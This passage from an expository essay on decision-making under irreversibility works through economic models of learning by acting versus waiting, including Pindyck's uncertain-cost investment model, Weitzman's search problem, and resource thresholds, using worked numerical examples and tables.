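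The 2011 version includes one example with curved benefits, in which *p* (the chance that preservation proves a mistake), *q* and *λ* are all one half. The planner preserves nothing when neither development nor time can provide information, 20 percent when only development can, 33 percent when only time can, and 41 percent when both can. Learning by acting can therefore still increase preservation when benefits are curved, but one example doesn't show how often it does.

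The planner is also risk-neutral. Attanasi and Montesano state that their results hold without this assumption, but they do not work through an example. They note that a risk-averse planner might develop part of the land even when news comes only with time, so partial development could be a hedge rather than a test. The model also assumes that development only reveals whether the land was worth preserving, which leaves out tests that may themselves cause the loss.

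With only two periods, the planner gets one chance to test. A planner with more periods could develop in stages and stop at the first news, which would spare some of the land that a single large test commits. Graham-Tomasi had already modeled many periods and nonlinear benefits, but in his model the information does not depend on what the planner does.

Other models relax different assumptions. Gilotte and de Lara (2005), in *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information*, give a general condition for comparing the best first decision with and without later information. It allows for learning by acting and for risks that depend on the decision, but still assumes two periods. According to Attanasi and Montesano, Marwah and Zhao (2010) studied land that an owner can convert between farming and wildlife habitat, where the loss of a species is permanent and money spent on preservation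 cannot be recovered. The study compared planners who learn by waiting, by acting or not at all, but did not consider planners who can learn both ways. Martzoukos (2003) combined the two kinds of learning in valuing business investments, but did not treat irreversibility.

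## When does uncertainty about cost argue for starting a project rather than delaying it?

A planner who tests a tract of land uses up some of the land to get the answer. A firm that develops a drug or builds a power plant can learn more cheaply, because the money it spends on the work also brings the project closer to completion. If the work turns out harder than expected, the firm can stop. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, a working paper published the following year in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, studied when a firm should start such a project if it can never recover the money it spends.

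Pindyck distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. *Technical uncertainty* concerns how much time, effort and material the project will take, and only working on the project resolves it. *Input-cost uncertainty* concerns the prices of labour, land and materials, and the regulations that determine how much of them the project needs. These change whether or not the firm is building, so the firm can learn about them by waiting. Both kinds of uncertainty make the opportunity to invest more valuable, because the firm can decline to build when costs are high, but technical uncertainty favours starting and input-cost uncertainty favours waiting.

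### Two small projects

In one of Pindyck's examples, a project has a payoff of 2.8 and its first phase costs 1. After that phase, the project is equally likely to be complete or to need a second phase costing 4. The average cost is 1 + (1/2 × 4) = 3, so a firm that had to finish the project would lose 0.2 on average. A firm that can stop will pay for the first phase and give up if the project needs the second, since it would be paying 4 to get 2.8. Starting is then worth −1 + (1/2 × 2.8) = 0.4 on average. The right to stop, which economists call the *option to abandon*, adds 0.6, because half the time it avoids a loss of 1.2.

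In Pindyck's other example, a firm can build now at a cost of 3 for a payoff of 3.2. By the next period the cost will move to either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and stay there. Building now earns 0.2. A firm that waits will build only if the cost falls to 2, so waiting is worth 1/2 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6. The firm should wait, for the same reason as the land planner who expects news.

The advice in each example reverses if the firm learns the cost in the other way. Suppose the firm in the first example could find out by waiting whether the total cost is 1 or 5. It would build only if the cost were 1, so waiting would be worth 1/2 × (2.8 − 1) = 0.9. In the second example, suppose the cost is either 2 or 4, and the firm can find out which only by spending the first 2. It would learn nothing by waiting, and starting would be worth 0.2.

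| Possible costs and payoff | Firm learns the cost only by building | Firm learns the cost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 1 or 5, payoff 2.8 | Start: 0.4 | Wait: 0.9 |
| Cost 2 or 4, payoff 3.2 | Start: 0.2 | Wait: 0.6 |

The option to abandon is worthless in the lower left entry because a firm that has spent 2 and needs to spend 2 more will still do so for the payoff of 3.2. Technical uncertainty encourages a firm to start only if the firm could discover something that would make it stop.

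Pindyck notes that an engineering study may reduce uncertainty about technical difficulty, so a firm can sometimes learn without starting the project. In the first example, a study that revealed whether the project needs the second phase would have a 50% chance of saving the firm from wasting 1. The firm should commission the study if it costs less than 0.5 and start building if it costs more.

### An equation for the remaining cost

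Real projects have many stages, and both kinds of uncertainty affect them at once. Pindyck describes how the expected cost of finishing a project, *K*, changes from moment to moment:

d*K* = −*I* d*t* + *β*√(*IK*) d*z* + *γK* d*w*

Here *I* is the rate at which the firm spends, d*t* is a short time interval, and d*z* and d*w* are independent random shocks with mean zero and variance d*t*. The term −*I* d*t* represents progress, because each dollar spent reduces the expected remaining cost by a dollar on average.

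The term *β*√(*IK*) d*z* represents technical uncertainty. It is zero when *I* is zero, so a firm that stops work learns nothing more about how hard the project is. While the firm is working, the shock can make the expected remaining cost fall faster than planned or even rise. The term *γK* d*w* represents input-cost uncertainty. It does not depend on *I*, so the expected cost keeps changing even when the project is idle. Both shocks shrink as *K* falls, so little uncertainty remains near completion.

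Suppose a project has an expected remaining cost of 10, the firm spends 2 a year, *β* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.2. Over the next month, the expected remaining cost falls by about 0.17 on average. Technical news moves it up or down with a standard deviation of about 0.65, and changes in input costs move it with a standard deviation of about 0.58. If the firm suspends work, only the changes from input costs continue.

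Pindyck assumes that the finished project has a known value *V* and that the firm can spend no more than *k* a year. He finds that the firm should either spend at the full rate or spend nothing, and that it should spend as long as *K* is below a critical value *K**. Write *F*(*K*) for what the opportunity to invest is worth when the expected remaining cost is *K*, and *F*′ and *F*″ for its slope and curvature. The firm should spend another dollar if

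−*F*′ + ½*β*²*KF*″ ≥ 1.

The term −*F*′ is the value of progress, or how much the opportunity gains when the expected cost falls by a dollar. The other term is the value of the information gained by spending a dollar. It is positive because the firm can stop, so a fall in the expected cost helps it more than an equal rise hurts it.

Input-cost uncertainty affects this condition only through *F*, because input costs change whether or not the firm spends. A firm that waits still owns an opportunity that a fall in prices could make valuable. The opportunity therefore loses less value as *K* rises, so a dollar of progress is worth less.

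### How far can the expected cost exceed the payoff?

With only technical uncertainty and an interest rate of zero, *K** has an exact formula. Pindyck derives it by solving a differential equation for *F*, but a shorter argument gives the same answer. Suppose the firm keeps spending until it either finishes the project or gives up because the expected remaining cost has risen to some limit *b*. Let *p* be the probability that it gives up.

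The firm's forecasts are right on average, so what it has spent plus what it still expects to spend must average out at the original *K*. When the firm gives up, it avoids a remaining cost of *b*. Its average spending is therefore *K* − *pb*, and it collects *V* with probability 1 − *p*. The opportunity is worth

*V*(1 − *p*) − (*K* − *pb*) = *V* − *K* + *p*(*b* − *V*).

The term *V* − *K* is the ordinary value of a project that the firm must finish, and *p*(*b* − *V*) is the value of the option to abandon it.

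The chance *p* depends on how close *K* is to the limit. The firm cannot expect *p* to rise or fall as news arrives, because it should already have revised *p* to reflect any expected change. Each dollar spent lowers *K* by one on average and adds a shock with variance *β*²*K*, so *p* must satisfy *p*′ = ½*β*²*Kp*″. The solution that equals 0 at completion and 1 at the limit is *p* = (*K*/*b*)^*m*, with *m* = 1 + 2/*β*².

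The firm chooses *b* to make *p*(*b* − *V*) as large as possible. A higher limit saves more when the firm reaches it, but the firm reaches it less often. Setting the derivative to zero gives *b* = *m*(*b* − *V*), and therefore

*K** = *mV*/(*m* − 1) = (1 + *β*²/2)*V*.

Without uncertainty, a firm should start a project only if the cost is below the payoff. With technical uncertainty, it should start even if the expected cost is somewhat higher. If the payoff *V* is 10 and the degree of technical uncertainty *β* is 1, the firm should start if the expected cost is below *K** = 15. A project with an expected cost of 12 would lose 2 on average if the firm had to finish it. If the firm can stop, it abandons the project about 51 percent of the time and spends 4.3 on average, and the opportunity is worth about 0.56.

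Pindyck shows that the variance of the total cost is *K*² × *β*²/(2 − *β*²), so a firm can convert a judgment about cost overruns into a value of *β*. If the standard deviation of the cost is 25 percent of its expected value, *β* is about 0.34 and *K** is 6 percent above the payoff. If it is 50 percent, *β* is about 0.63 and *K** is 20 percent above the payoff. He considers this range fairly typical, so the encouragement to start is usually modest.

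The effect can be much larger when the early work is especially informative. In the first small example, suppose the high possible cost of the second phase were 40 instead of 4. The average cost of the project would rise from 3 to 21, but starting would still be worth 0.4, because the firm learns the second phase's cost after spending only 1. In the equation, uncertainty is spread evenly over the project, but Pindyck acknowledges that *K** could rise far more if early phases resolved most of it.

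### Research that a firm can drop

Pindyck places his model in a class of search problems that Weitzman (1979) analysed in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In Weitzman's problem, a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward, and she must pay a fee and wait to learn what it is. She can keep only one reward, so she must decide which box to open next and when to stop.

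One of his examples is a research department that can develop two cheaper ways of making the same product, with interest at 10 percent per period. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha alone has an expected value of 55.5, and omega alone 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, because the expected value is then 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the department avoids the cost of developing alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available.

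Weitzman proved that Pandora can rank the boxes by *reservation price*, the certain reward that would leave her indifferent between accepting it and opening a given box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price and stop once she holds a reward above the reservation prices of all the remaining boxes. Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. Improving a box's good outcomes raises its reservation price, but worsening its bad outcomes may not change it, because she need not keep a bad reward. In Pindyck's model, each dollar of spending is like a box and the progress it brings is like the reward, but the firm has to open the boxes in a fixed order.

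Weitzman's searcher cannot stop partway through opening a box or discover that it costs more to open than she thought. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, let the decision-maker stop partway. In their main model, a project pays off only after every stage is complete, and the firm pays for each stage as it goes. The final benefit is uncertain, and each stage reveals more about it. They assume that the benefit is normally distributed and that the standard deviation of what remains unknown falls in proportion to the expected remaining cost.

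Under their rule the firm should continue as long as

*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*],

where *C* is the expected remaining cost, *μ* is the benefit the firm currently expects, and *Y* is a normal variable with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the remaining uncertainty. The right-hand side is the average of those values of *Y* that are at least *μ*. For an expected cost of 10 and no uncertainty, the firm needs an expected benefit of 10. If the standard deviation is 5, it needs about 7.9, and if the standard deviation is 10, it needs only about 3. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the cost, the firm should continue even if it expects no benefit at all, since it will finish only if the prospects improve.

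Uncertainty about running costs has no effect on this rule, because the firm learns nothing about the cost of later stages from the cost of an earlier one. Pindyck drops that assumption in his model of technical uncertainty, where an expensive early phase gives the firm reason to expect the rest of the project to be expensive too.

Roberts and Weitzman also argued that a firm able to rearrange the stages of a project should begin with those that resolve the most uncertainty per dollar. In their example of a new aircraft, wind-tunnel tests on small models greatly reduce the uncertainty and use little of the budget. At that stage a firm can justify going ahead even if the project's expected return looks very poor.

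In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the rule to whether the US government should subsidize the development of liquid fuel from coal. They used data from mid-1980, when estimates of the fuel's cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. Their base case assumed a $10 billion development programme that would reduce the standard deviation of the estimated cost by $10 a barrel. If the fuel proved competitive, the programme would lead after ten years to an industry producing a million barrels a day. They calculated that the government should continue the programme as long as it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil.

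The limit is so high because the subsidy, spread over the industry's eventual output at their 5 percent interest rate, comes to only about $2.50 a barrel. That is a small price for finding out whether the cost might be $10 or $20 lower than expected. This result depends on the government stopping after bad news. They argued against an all-or-nothing "crash program", which would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test at a premium of $11. The result also depends on the assumed $10, because less informative development would justify a smaller premium.

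Even a firm with the right to stop a project may not use it well. According to Pindyck, MacKie-Mason (1991) found that projects end too often when managers decide whether to continue, investors pay, and the two groups have conflicting interests and different information about costs.

### The two kinds of uncertainty together

With a positive interest rate, Pindyck had to calculate *K** numerically. His main table uses a payoff of 10, a maximum spending rate of 2 a year and an interest rate of 5 percent. These are some of its values, rounded:

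| | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.1 | *γ* = 0.2 | *γ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| *β* = 0.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| *β* = 1 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |

With no uncertainty, *K** is 8.9 instead of 10, because the firm spends money throughout construction and receives the payoff only at the end. Technical uncertainty with *β* = 1 raises it to 13.8. Input-cost uncertainty with *γ* = 0.2 lowers it to 4.9, so the payoff has to be about twice the expected cost before the firm should start. With both, *K** is 7.6, so the firm should delay a project with an expected cost of 8 that would be worth starting without uncertainty, even though its technical uncertainty is very large.

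Because *β* describes the whole project and *γ* describes changes per year, the two can't be compared directly. A project with an expected cost of 8.9 takes about four and a half years at this spending rate. Over that time, a *γ* of 0.2 produces a standard deviation of about 42 percent in the cost of a project that has not started. A *β* between 0.5 and 0.6 gives a similar spread, but it raises *K** by only 14 to 20 percent, while the *γ* of 0.2 lowers it by 45 percent. The incentive to wait and see how prices change is therefore stronger than the incentive to learn by starting, even when the total uncertainty is about the same.

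In an earlier draft of the same paper, Pindyck notes that a *γ* of 0.2 would be high for wages but low for materials such as copper, steel or oil. He concludes that input-cost uncertainty will usually dominate for large industrial projects. The main exception is research and development, where *β* can easily exceed 1.

A firm that crosses *K** should abandon the project for good if it faces only technical uncertainty, since nothing will change while it is idle. If it faces input-cost uncertainty, it should suspend the project and may resume it if costs fall. At a zero interest rate, a firm facing input-cost uncertainty would never build, because it would lose nothing by waiting for a still lower cost.

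The case for waiting is stronger if input costs tend to rise and fall with the stock market, because the opportunity to invest then gains value when the market is down and so acts as insurance for investors. In the second small example, discounting future costs at 25 percent raises the value of waiting from 0.6 to 0.8. In the full model, Pindyck finds that a strong link to the market can lower *K** by a further quarter, while a weak link makes almost no difference.

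### Nuclear power plants in 1982

Pindyck applied the model to American utilities deciding whether to start or continue building nuclear plants at the end of 1982. This was about three years after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and construction costs were rising sharply. He put the value of a kilowatt of nuclear capacity at $2,000 and its mean expected cost at $1,435, in 1985 dollars. He assumed that construction took ten years and that the real interest rate was 4.5 percent. These are the values of *K** in the working paper, in dollars per kilowatt:

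| | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.07 | *γ* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0 | 1,550 | 1,251 | 867 |
| *β* = 0.24 | 1,609 | 1,260 | 871 |
| *β* = 0.59 | 1,881 | 1,293 | 887 |

Without input-cost uncertainty, the average plant at $1,435 was worth building. With it, every value of *K** was below $1,435, so a utility should have waited to see how regulation developed. With *β* = 0, the right to build was worth $121 per kilowatt without uncertainty and $465 with *γ* = 0.20, even though the utility should not have built yet in the second case.

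The entries in the nuclear table that combine the two kinds of uncertainty look too low. In Pindyck's general table, a *β* of 0.6 raises *K** by 19 or 20 percent whatever the value of *γ*. In the nuclear table, a *β* of 0.59 raises it by 21 percent when *γ* is zero but by only 2 or 3 percent in the other columns. Slower construction does not explain the difference. Solving his equations with the nuclear figures gives about $1,510 instead of $1,293 and about $1,030 instead of $887. The most likely explanation is a numerical error in the working paper.

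The correction changes one conclusion. The average plant was worth building with the high value of *β* and the low value of *γ*, though still not with *γ* at 0.20. Pindyck warned that multiplying the separate effects of the two uncertainties would give a misleading answer of $1,518, but that figure is close to the corrected one.

Pindyck separated the two kinds of uncertainty using the fact that only uncertainty about input costs grows with the time horizon. His data came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that regularly surveyed the expected costs of 50 to 60 plants that utilities were planning or building. He estimated *β*, which measures technical uncertainty, from differences between plants in the same year, and *γ*, which measures uncertainty about input costs, from changes in the average forecast from year to year. Lewis Perl had attributed part of the differences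 between plants to factors such as wages, plant size and the designers' experience. The unexplained part had a standard deviation of 17 percent, which implies a *β* of 0.24. The total standard deviation was 46 percent, which implies a *β* of 0.59.

Both estimates are weak. The spread between forecasts measures how much utilities disagreed, which may differ from how wrong they were. If every utility had underestimated the difficulty of building a reactor, their forecasts could have been close together even though the true technical uncertainty was large.

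The estimate of *γ* comes from only six annual averages, for 1977 to 1982. The average forecast rose by 11 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 7 percent. Pindyck thought utilities might reasonably have expected a rise of 5 percent, and he says this assumption increases the standard deviation to 20 percent. But combining the 7 percent standard deviation with the 6-point gap between the actual and expected rise gives only about 9 percent. It is unclear how he arrived at 20 percent, the high estimate on which the strongest case for waiting depends.

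The yearly averages may also mix the two kinds of uncertainty. As builders discovered how difficult the plants were to build, they would have raised their forecasts, and the average would have risen even if no price or regulation had changed. Pindyck attributes most of the input-cost uncertainty to unpredictable changes in regulation, which a single utility could treat as independent of its own decision. But regulators presumably learned partly from the plants that the industry built, so if every utility had waited, less information might have become available.

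The model also assumes that costs have no upward trend and rise only by chance. If utilities expected costs to keep rising by 5 percent a year, delay would have been less attractive than these values of *K** imply. Pindyck also assumes that a utility could stop at no cost and resume later. In the first small example, a closing cost of 0.8 would remove the whole gain from starting.

With *γ* at 0.20, Pindyck calculated that utilities should have stopped work even on plants that were 40 percent complete, whose remaining cost would have been about $860 per kilowatt. With the corrected figure of $1,030 for the high value of *β*, the limit is nearer 28 percent. Utilities did cancel plants at these stages, including Virginia Electric's two unfinished North Anna units at 10 percent and Marble Hill in Indiana at 35 percent. They also cancelled the Zimmer plant when it was more than 90 percent complete.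 Under the model, that decision could be justified only if finishing Zimmer would have cost several times as much as the average forecast implied.

These cancellations are consistent with the model, but they do not test it. Utilities would also have cancelled plants if expected costs had risen too far or if they had come to expect less demand for electricity. A test would have to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately for many projects with similar expected costs and payoffs, then check whether firms start sooner when technical uncertainty is greater and later when input-cost uncertainty is greater. Pindyck's calculation shows only what utilities should have done if his estimates were right.

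## What if the test itself can cross a point of no return?

A utility that cancels an unfinished power plant loses the money it has spent, and a planner who tests part of a tract loses that part, but both can still use bad news to protect what remains. Other tests may leave nothing to protect. A fishing fleet that takes a little more each year may learn that it is taking too much only when the stock collapses. Economists describe such cases with a *threshold*, an unknown level of use or pollution beyond which a system changes for good. Someone can find the threshold by going further, but they learn that a level is too high only by causing the harm.

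### A single move

Suppose a planner can set the use of a resource anywhere from 0 to 1, and the yearly return equals the level of use. If use ever exceeds a certain threshold, the resource collapses at once and returns nothing from then on. The planner knows that a level *s* is safe, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between *s* and 1.

If the planner raises use to *y*, the chance that the threshold is above *y* is (1 − *y*)/(1 − *s*). Average yearly income is therefore *y*(1 − *y*)/(1 − *s*), which is highest when *y* is 1/2. If *s* is already above 1/2, any increase lowers average income, so the planner should keep use at *s*.

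| Safe level | Yearly income from staying | Best plan | Average yearly income from the best plan | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Move to 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Move to 0.5 | 0.3125 | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Move to 0.5 | 0.417 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Stay | 0.6 | 0 |

Reaching 0.5 in small steps is no safer than moving there at once. Suppose the planner starts at 0.2 and stops for a year at 0.35. The resource survives the first step with probability 0.8125 and the second with probability 0.769, so it survives both with probability 0.625, the same as for a single move. Average income during the year at 0.35 is 0.284, compared with 0.3125 for moving directly to 0.5. The planner gets no warning at 0.35, so stopping there only postpones part of the benefit.

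The same reasoning applies to every possible plan. Before a collapse the planner never learns anything that would change the plan, and afterwards there is nothing left to decide, so a plan is a list of levels for each year. Let *M* be the highest level used up to a given year. The resource has survived with probability (1 − *M*)/(1 − *s*), and it earns at most *M*, so average income that year is at most *M*(1 − *M*)/(1 − *s*). This limit is largest at *M* = 1/2, so a planner who starts below 1/2 and moves to 1/2 at once gets the highest possible average in every year, whatever the interest rate. Other beliefs about the threshold would change the best level, but a single move would still be best.

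A planner who could not observe the collapse would choose the same plan. The testing value is therefore zero, and the planner takes the risk only for the extra income.

Information that arrives with time is still valuable. Suppose a study will locate the threshold whatever the planner does, and the planner will then raise use to that level. Let *D* be the present value of 1 paid when the results arrive. The best level until then maximizes (1 − *D*)*y*(1 − *y*) + *D*(1 − *y*²)/2, where the second term is the discounted average income after the results arrive, counted as zero if the threshold has already been crossed. The solution is *y* = (1 − *D*)/(2 − *D*), or the safe level if that is higher. At 5 percent interest, a planner starting from 0.2 should stay there if the results will arrive within about six years, and should move only to 0.28 if they will take ten.

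### Models in which the collapse is immediate

The closest published match to this example is *Threatening Thresholds?* (Diekert 2015), which models several users of a resource that replenishes fully but collapses if total use exceeds a threshold in any one period. In the model, if increasing use is worthwhile at all, the users do it once, and they explore less when the safe level is more valuable.

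The result depends on the assumption that a collapse is equally bad no matter how far use exceeds the threshold. In the published version, Diekert reports that exploration may be gradual when the damage depends on how far use exceeds it. In the example, a single move from 0.2 to 0.5 that crosses the threshold overshoots it by 0.15 on average, while two equal steps overshoot it by 0.075 on average. Smaller steps then reduce the damage, but they still give no warning.

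A stock such as greenhouse gases in the air changes gradually, so the planner has to decide where to stop. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) credits Tsur and Zemel (1994) with the basic result. If crossing the threshold causes an immediate collapse, there is a range of levels in which the planner should neither raise the stock nor reduce it. Raising it risks a collapse, and reducing it gives up income without making the system safer, because the system would already have collapsed if the current level were unsafe.

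Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014) builds this kind of learning into a numerical model of climate and the economy. The policymaker in the model observes how the system responds in each period and updates beliefs about where the threshold lies. According to Wiskich (2019), each possible threshold temperature in the model is equally likely to trigger tipping, much like the positions in the example. *Watch Your Step* finds that the possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by more as time passes and lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. The example has a similar pattern. The chance that the next 0.01 of use crosses the threshold rises from 1.25 percent at a safe level of 0.2 to 2 percent at 0.5, because each safe step leaves a smaller range in which the threshold could lie.

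All these results assume the planner finds out at once if it has crossed the point of no return. Liski and Salanié argue that this assumption fits most real cases badly. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the point at which large-scale melting is inevitable, and nobody would know for a long time.

### When the damage arrives late

Suppose that crossing the threshold in the example starts a collapse that the planner cannot see until it arrives. The collapse arrives at a constant rate of 10 percent a year, so it takes ten years on average. At 5 percent interest, income that lasts only until the collapse is worth a third as much as permanent income. A planner starting from 0.2 therefore maximizes *y*(1 − *y*) + *y*(*y* − 0.2)/3 and chooses 0.7 instead of 0.5. The planner accepts a 62.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold because the resource still yields income until it collapses.

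A single move is still best here. By pausing, the planner would eventually learn whether earlier steps were harmless, but could do nothing about a collapse already under way, and cutting use would only give up income.

Waiting becomes valuable if the planner can do something in the meantime. Suppose that a collapse also costs 30 times the level of use at the moment it arrives, perhaps because more people then depend on the resource. If a collapse is certain, each unit of use earns 1 a year but adds 10 percent of 30, or 3, to the expected yearly loss, so the planner should stop using the resource altogether. A planner who is unsure should still stop if the probability that a collapse is under way exceeds one third.

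Liski and Salanié call this probability the *legacy* of the past. Suppose a previous planner has just raised use from 0.2 to 0.6, so the legacy is one half. The new planner should cut use to zero. Each year without a collapse makes it more likely that the threshold lies above 0.6, and after almost seven years the legacy has fallen to one third. The planner should then return to 0.6 and go no higher. This plan is worth about 40 percent more than staying at 0.6 throughout. If the previous planner had made the same move twenty years earlier, the legacy would be only about 12 percent and the new planner should carry on. The right choice therefore depends on when use was raised, as well as on its current level and the planner's initial beliefs.

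In this example, waiting is mainly useful after someone has already taken a rash step. A planner who controls the pace from the beginning gains much less from it. Under the same assumptions, starting from 0.2 with no legacy, the best plan is to move to about 0.31 at once and then rise gradually towards 0.375, covering half the remaining distance about every eleven and a half years. As years pass without a sign that earlier steps crossed the point of no return, those steps look safer and further steps become more worthwhile. But the best single move, to 0.34, comes within half a percent of this plan's value.

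Liski and Salanié show that, in general, the best kind of policy depends on which of two levels is higher. The first is the level at which a planner who is sure that past steps were harmless would stop exploring, and the second is the level that a planner who is sure that a collapse is coming would choose. When the damage hardly depends on use at the time of collapse, the first level is lower. In the example without the extra cost, it is 0.6, while a planner who was sure of a collapse would want as much use as possible. A greater legacy then leads the planner to stop at a higher level because the good times may be ending anyway, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

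When the damage rises steeply with use, the order reverses. In the example with the extra cost, the two levels are 0.375 and zero. A greater legacy then makes the planner more cautious for a while but does not affect where use finally settles.

They illustrate both cases with a simulated epidemic in which too many infections may set off a breakdown of the health system. In the first simulation, the planner puts economic output ahead of preventing deaths. Infections start at 32 in the model's units, and the planner lets them rise to between 50 and 110, stopping at a higher level if the legacy is greater. In the second, the planner mainly wants to reduce deaths, and infections start at 230. The planner imposes a complete lockdown, which lasts longer if the legacy is greater, then relaxes it as time passes without a breakdown and lets infections climb back to 230. The parameter values were chosen,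 not estimated from a real disease, so the simulations show that each policy can be rational but not which one was right for any country.

They find a similar pattern for a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit without setting off a catastrophe. If damage rises steeply enough with cumulative emissions, a planner who inherits large enough past emissions should remove carbon first and use the inherited budget again later.

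In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner's actions do not affect the delay between crossing the threshold and the collapse. Cutting use can make the collapse less damaging but cannot postpone it, and going back across the threshold cannot prevent it. Other climate models assume that a lower stock delays the catastrophe, which would strengthen the case for cutting back. Liski and Salanié know of only one other paper that combines an unknown threshold with a delay, by Guillouët and Martimort (2024), in which crossing the threshold raises the rate at which a catastrophe arrives.

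Tankov (2025) changes the detection assumption in another way. His decision-makers do not know how much of the carbon budget remains, and they have only noisy measurements of whether the climate has already tipped. They dislike cutting emissions before tipping and the physical risks afterwards. The best policy alternates between strong and weak climate action as the perceived likelihood of having tipped rises and falls, which an outsider would mistake for indecision.

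### When warning signs come first

Small steps help when warning signs appear before a system collapses. Suppose that in the original example, with immediate and permanent collapse, an unmistakable sign appears within a year whenever use is within 0.1 of the threshold. A planner who sees no sign after a year at 0.2 knows that 0.3 is safe. The planner can raise use by 0.1 each year and stop when the sign appears, without ever crossing the threshold.

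The table compares average income under this plan with the single move to 0.5.

| Year | Single move to 0.5 | Steps of 0.1 until a sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3125 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.2875 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.3625 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 0.475 |
| 8 and later | 0.3125 | 0.55 |

The planner gives up some income in the first two years and gains permanently from the third year on. A larger step would risk jumping past the warning zone into a collapse.

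The advantage shrinks if the signs are unreliable. If there are no signs to watch for, a step from 0.2 to 0.3 has a one in eight chance of crossing the threshold. If the sign fails to appear half the time, a planner who has seen none still runs a risk of about one in fifteen. A planner who takes the absence of a sign as proof of safety could end up taking many such steps.

In *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) study a more general kind of warning, using a model with no threshold. It is uncertain whether an irreversible action, such as adopting a new technology, is profitable at all. Everyone who has acted keeps producing noisy public evidence, so the evidence accumulates faster the more people have acted.

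They find that a planner acting for everyone should expand only when confidence in the technology reaches a new high, and wait otherwise. In their numerical example, the first adopters gain 1 if the technology is good and lose 1/2 if it is bad. Later adopters gain less from a good technology. A planner who expected to learn nothing would start once the probability that the technology is good reached one third. A planner who expects to learn should start somewhat earlier, when the first adoptions still lose money on average, because many later decisions can use what they reveal. At high levels of confidence, the planner who expects to learn should instead expand later than the one who doesn't. Few remaining decisions could use new evidence by then, so it is better to hold back the last adoptions until the existing ones have revealed more.

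In this model, only people who have already adopted can be harmed, so starting small limits the harm a test can do. In the threshold example, however, even a small start puts the whole resource at risk.

Two papers on business investment make related assumptions, also without a threshold. In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024), a firm learns a project's value faster the more it has invested, and the paper shows that under some conditions the firm should invest gradually. In *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (2025), an investor learns by acquiring units that are already established, so a larger purchase brings more information.

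An international team led by the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand found little evidence of thresholds in published results from more than 4,600 field experiments, according to the University of Oldenburg. The team warned that a focus on tipping points may lead policymakers to overlook gradual damage. If harm grows gradually, a small test causes a small, measurable harm, and the planner can learn from it. The finding doesn't rule out thresholds in particular systems, and a short experiment on a small plot might miss one that appears only over decades or across a whole region.

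### When the damage can be repaired

Suppose the collapse is immediate but the planner can undo it. A crossing costs 2 in restoration and lost income, which at 5 percent interest equals 0.1 a year, and afterwards the planner returns to the safe level. A planner who will try only one new level should choose *y* = (1 + *s* − 0.1)/2. Starting from 0.2, that is 0.55, slightly more than in the permanent case. Repair makes a bigger difference to planners who already have a good safe level. With *s* at 0.7, any exploration is a mistake if collapse is permanent, but with repair the planner should try 0.8, which raises average income from 0.7 to 0.733. With repair, exploration is worthwhile as long as the range in which the threshold may lie is wider than 0.1.

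Finding out that the threshold has been crossed is also useful again. If a planner starts at 0.2 and finds at 0.55 that they have crossed it, the threshold must lie between those two values. That range is still wide enough to justify another attempt, at 0.325, which may cross the threshold a second time.

Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, analyse this case for a pollutant that causes damage above a fixed but unknown level. The damage is reversible at a cost, and the manager learns from each pollution level before choosing the next. Their computations suggest that the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold several times before the manager stops.

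They measure experimentation as the difference between the best level of activity with learning and the best level without it, and find that as restoration becomes more expensive, experimentation rises over some range of costs and falls over another. Part of the explanation may be that when restoration is very cheap, a manager who ignores learning already pollutes freely, so learning adds little, and when it is very expensive, nobody should experiment much. Cheaper restoration therefore encourages bolder activity in the example, but it need not increase the part of that activity done for the sake of learning.

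They also find that managers with a higher discount rate, who care less about the future, experiment less. The manager bears the costs of a crossing now but benefits from knowing the threshold later. In the permanent case, the interest rate made no difference to the single move, because the planner never uses what the move reveals. When restoration costs are high, the rule for when to stop experimenting is the same with endless decisions ahead as with only two, so a manager deciding whether to stop needs to consider only one further decision.

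## What happens when others can watch the experiment?

The planners and firms described so far paid for their own tests and were the only ones to use the results. Often others can use the results too, so one party learns by waiting while another learns by acting. For example, a utility that put off building a reactor in 1982 could learn from the plants that other utilities went on to finish. Only work on a project resolves technical uncertainty, but a firm can still learn by waiting if a rival does that work where the firm can observe it.

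### Two tracts over the same rock

Suppose two adjoining tracts share the same geology. There is a one-quarter chance that both contain oil, worth 10 per tract, and otherwise neither does. A well costs 3 and shows whether the tracts contain oil. Someone who owns both will drill one, which loses 0.5 on average (a quarter of 10, minus 3). If that well strikes oil, the owner drills the other tract for a sure gain of 7, which adds 1.75 on average (a quarter of 7). The plan is therefore worth 1.25.

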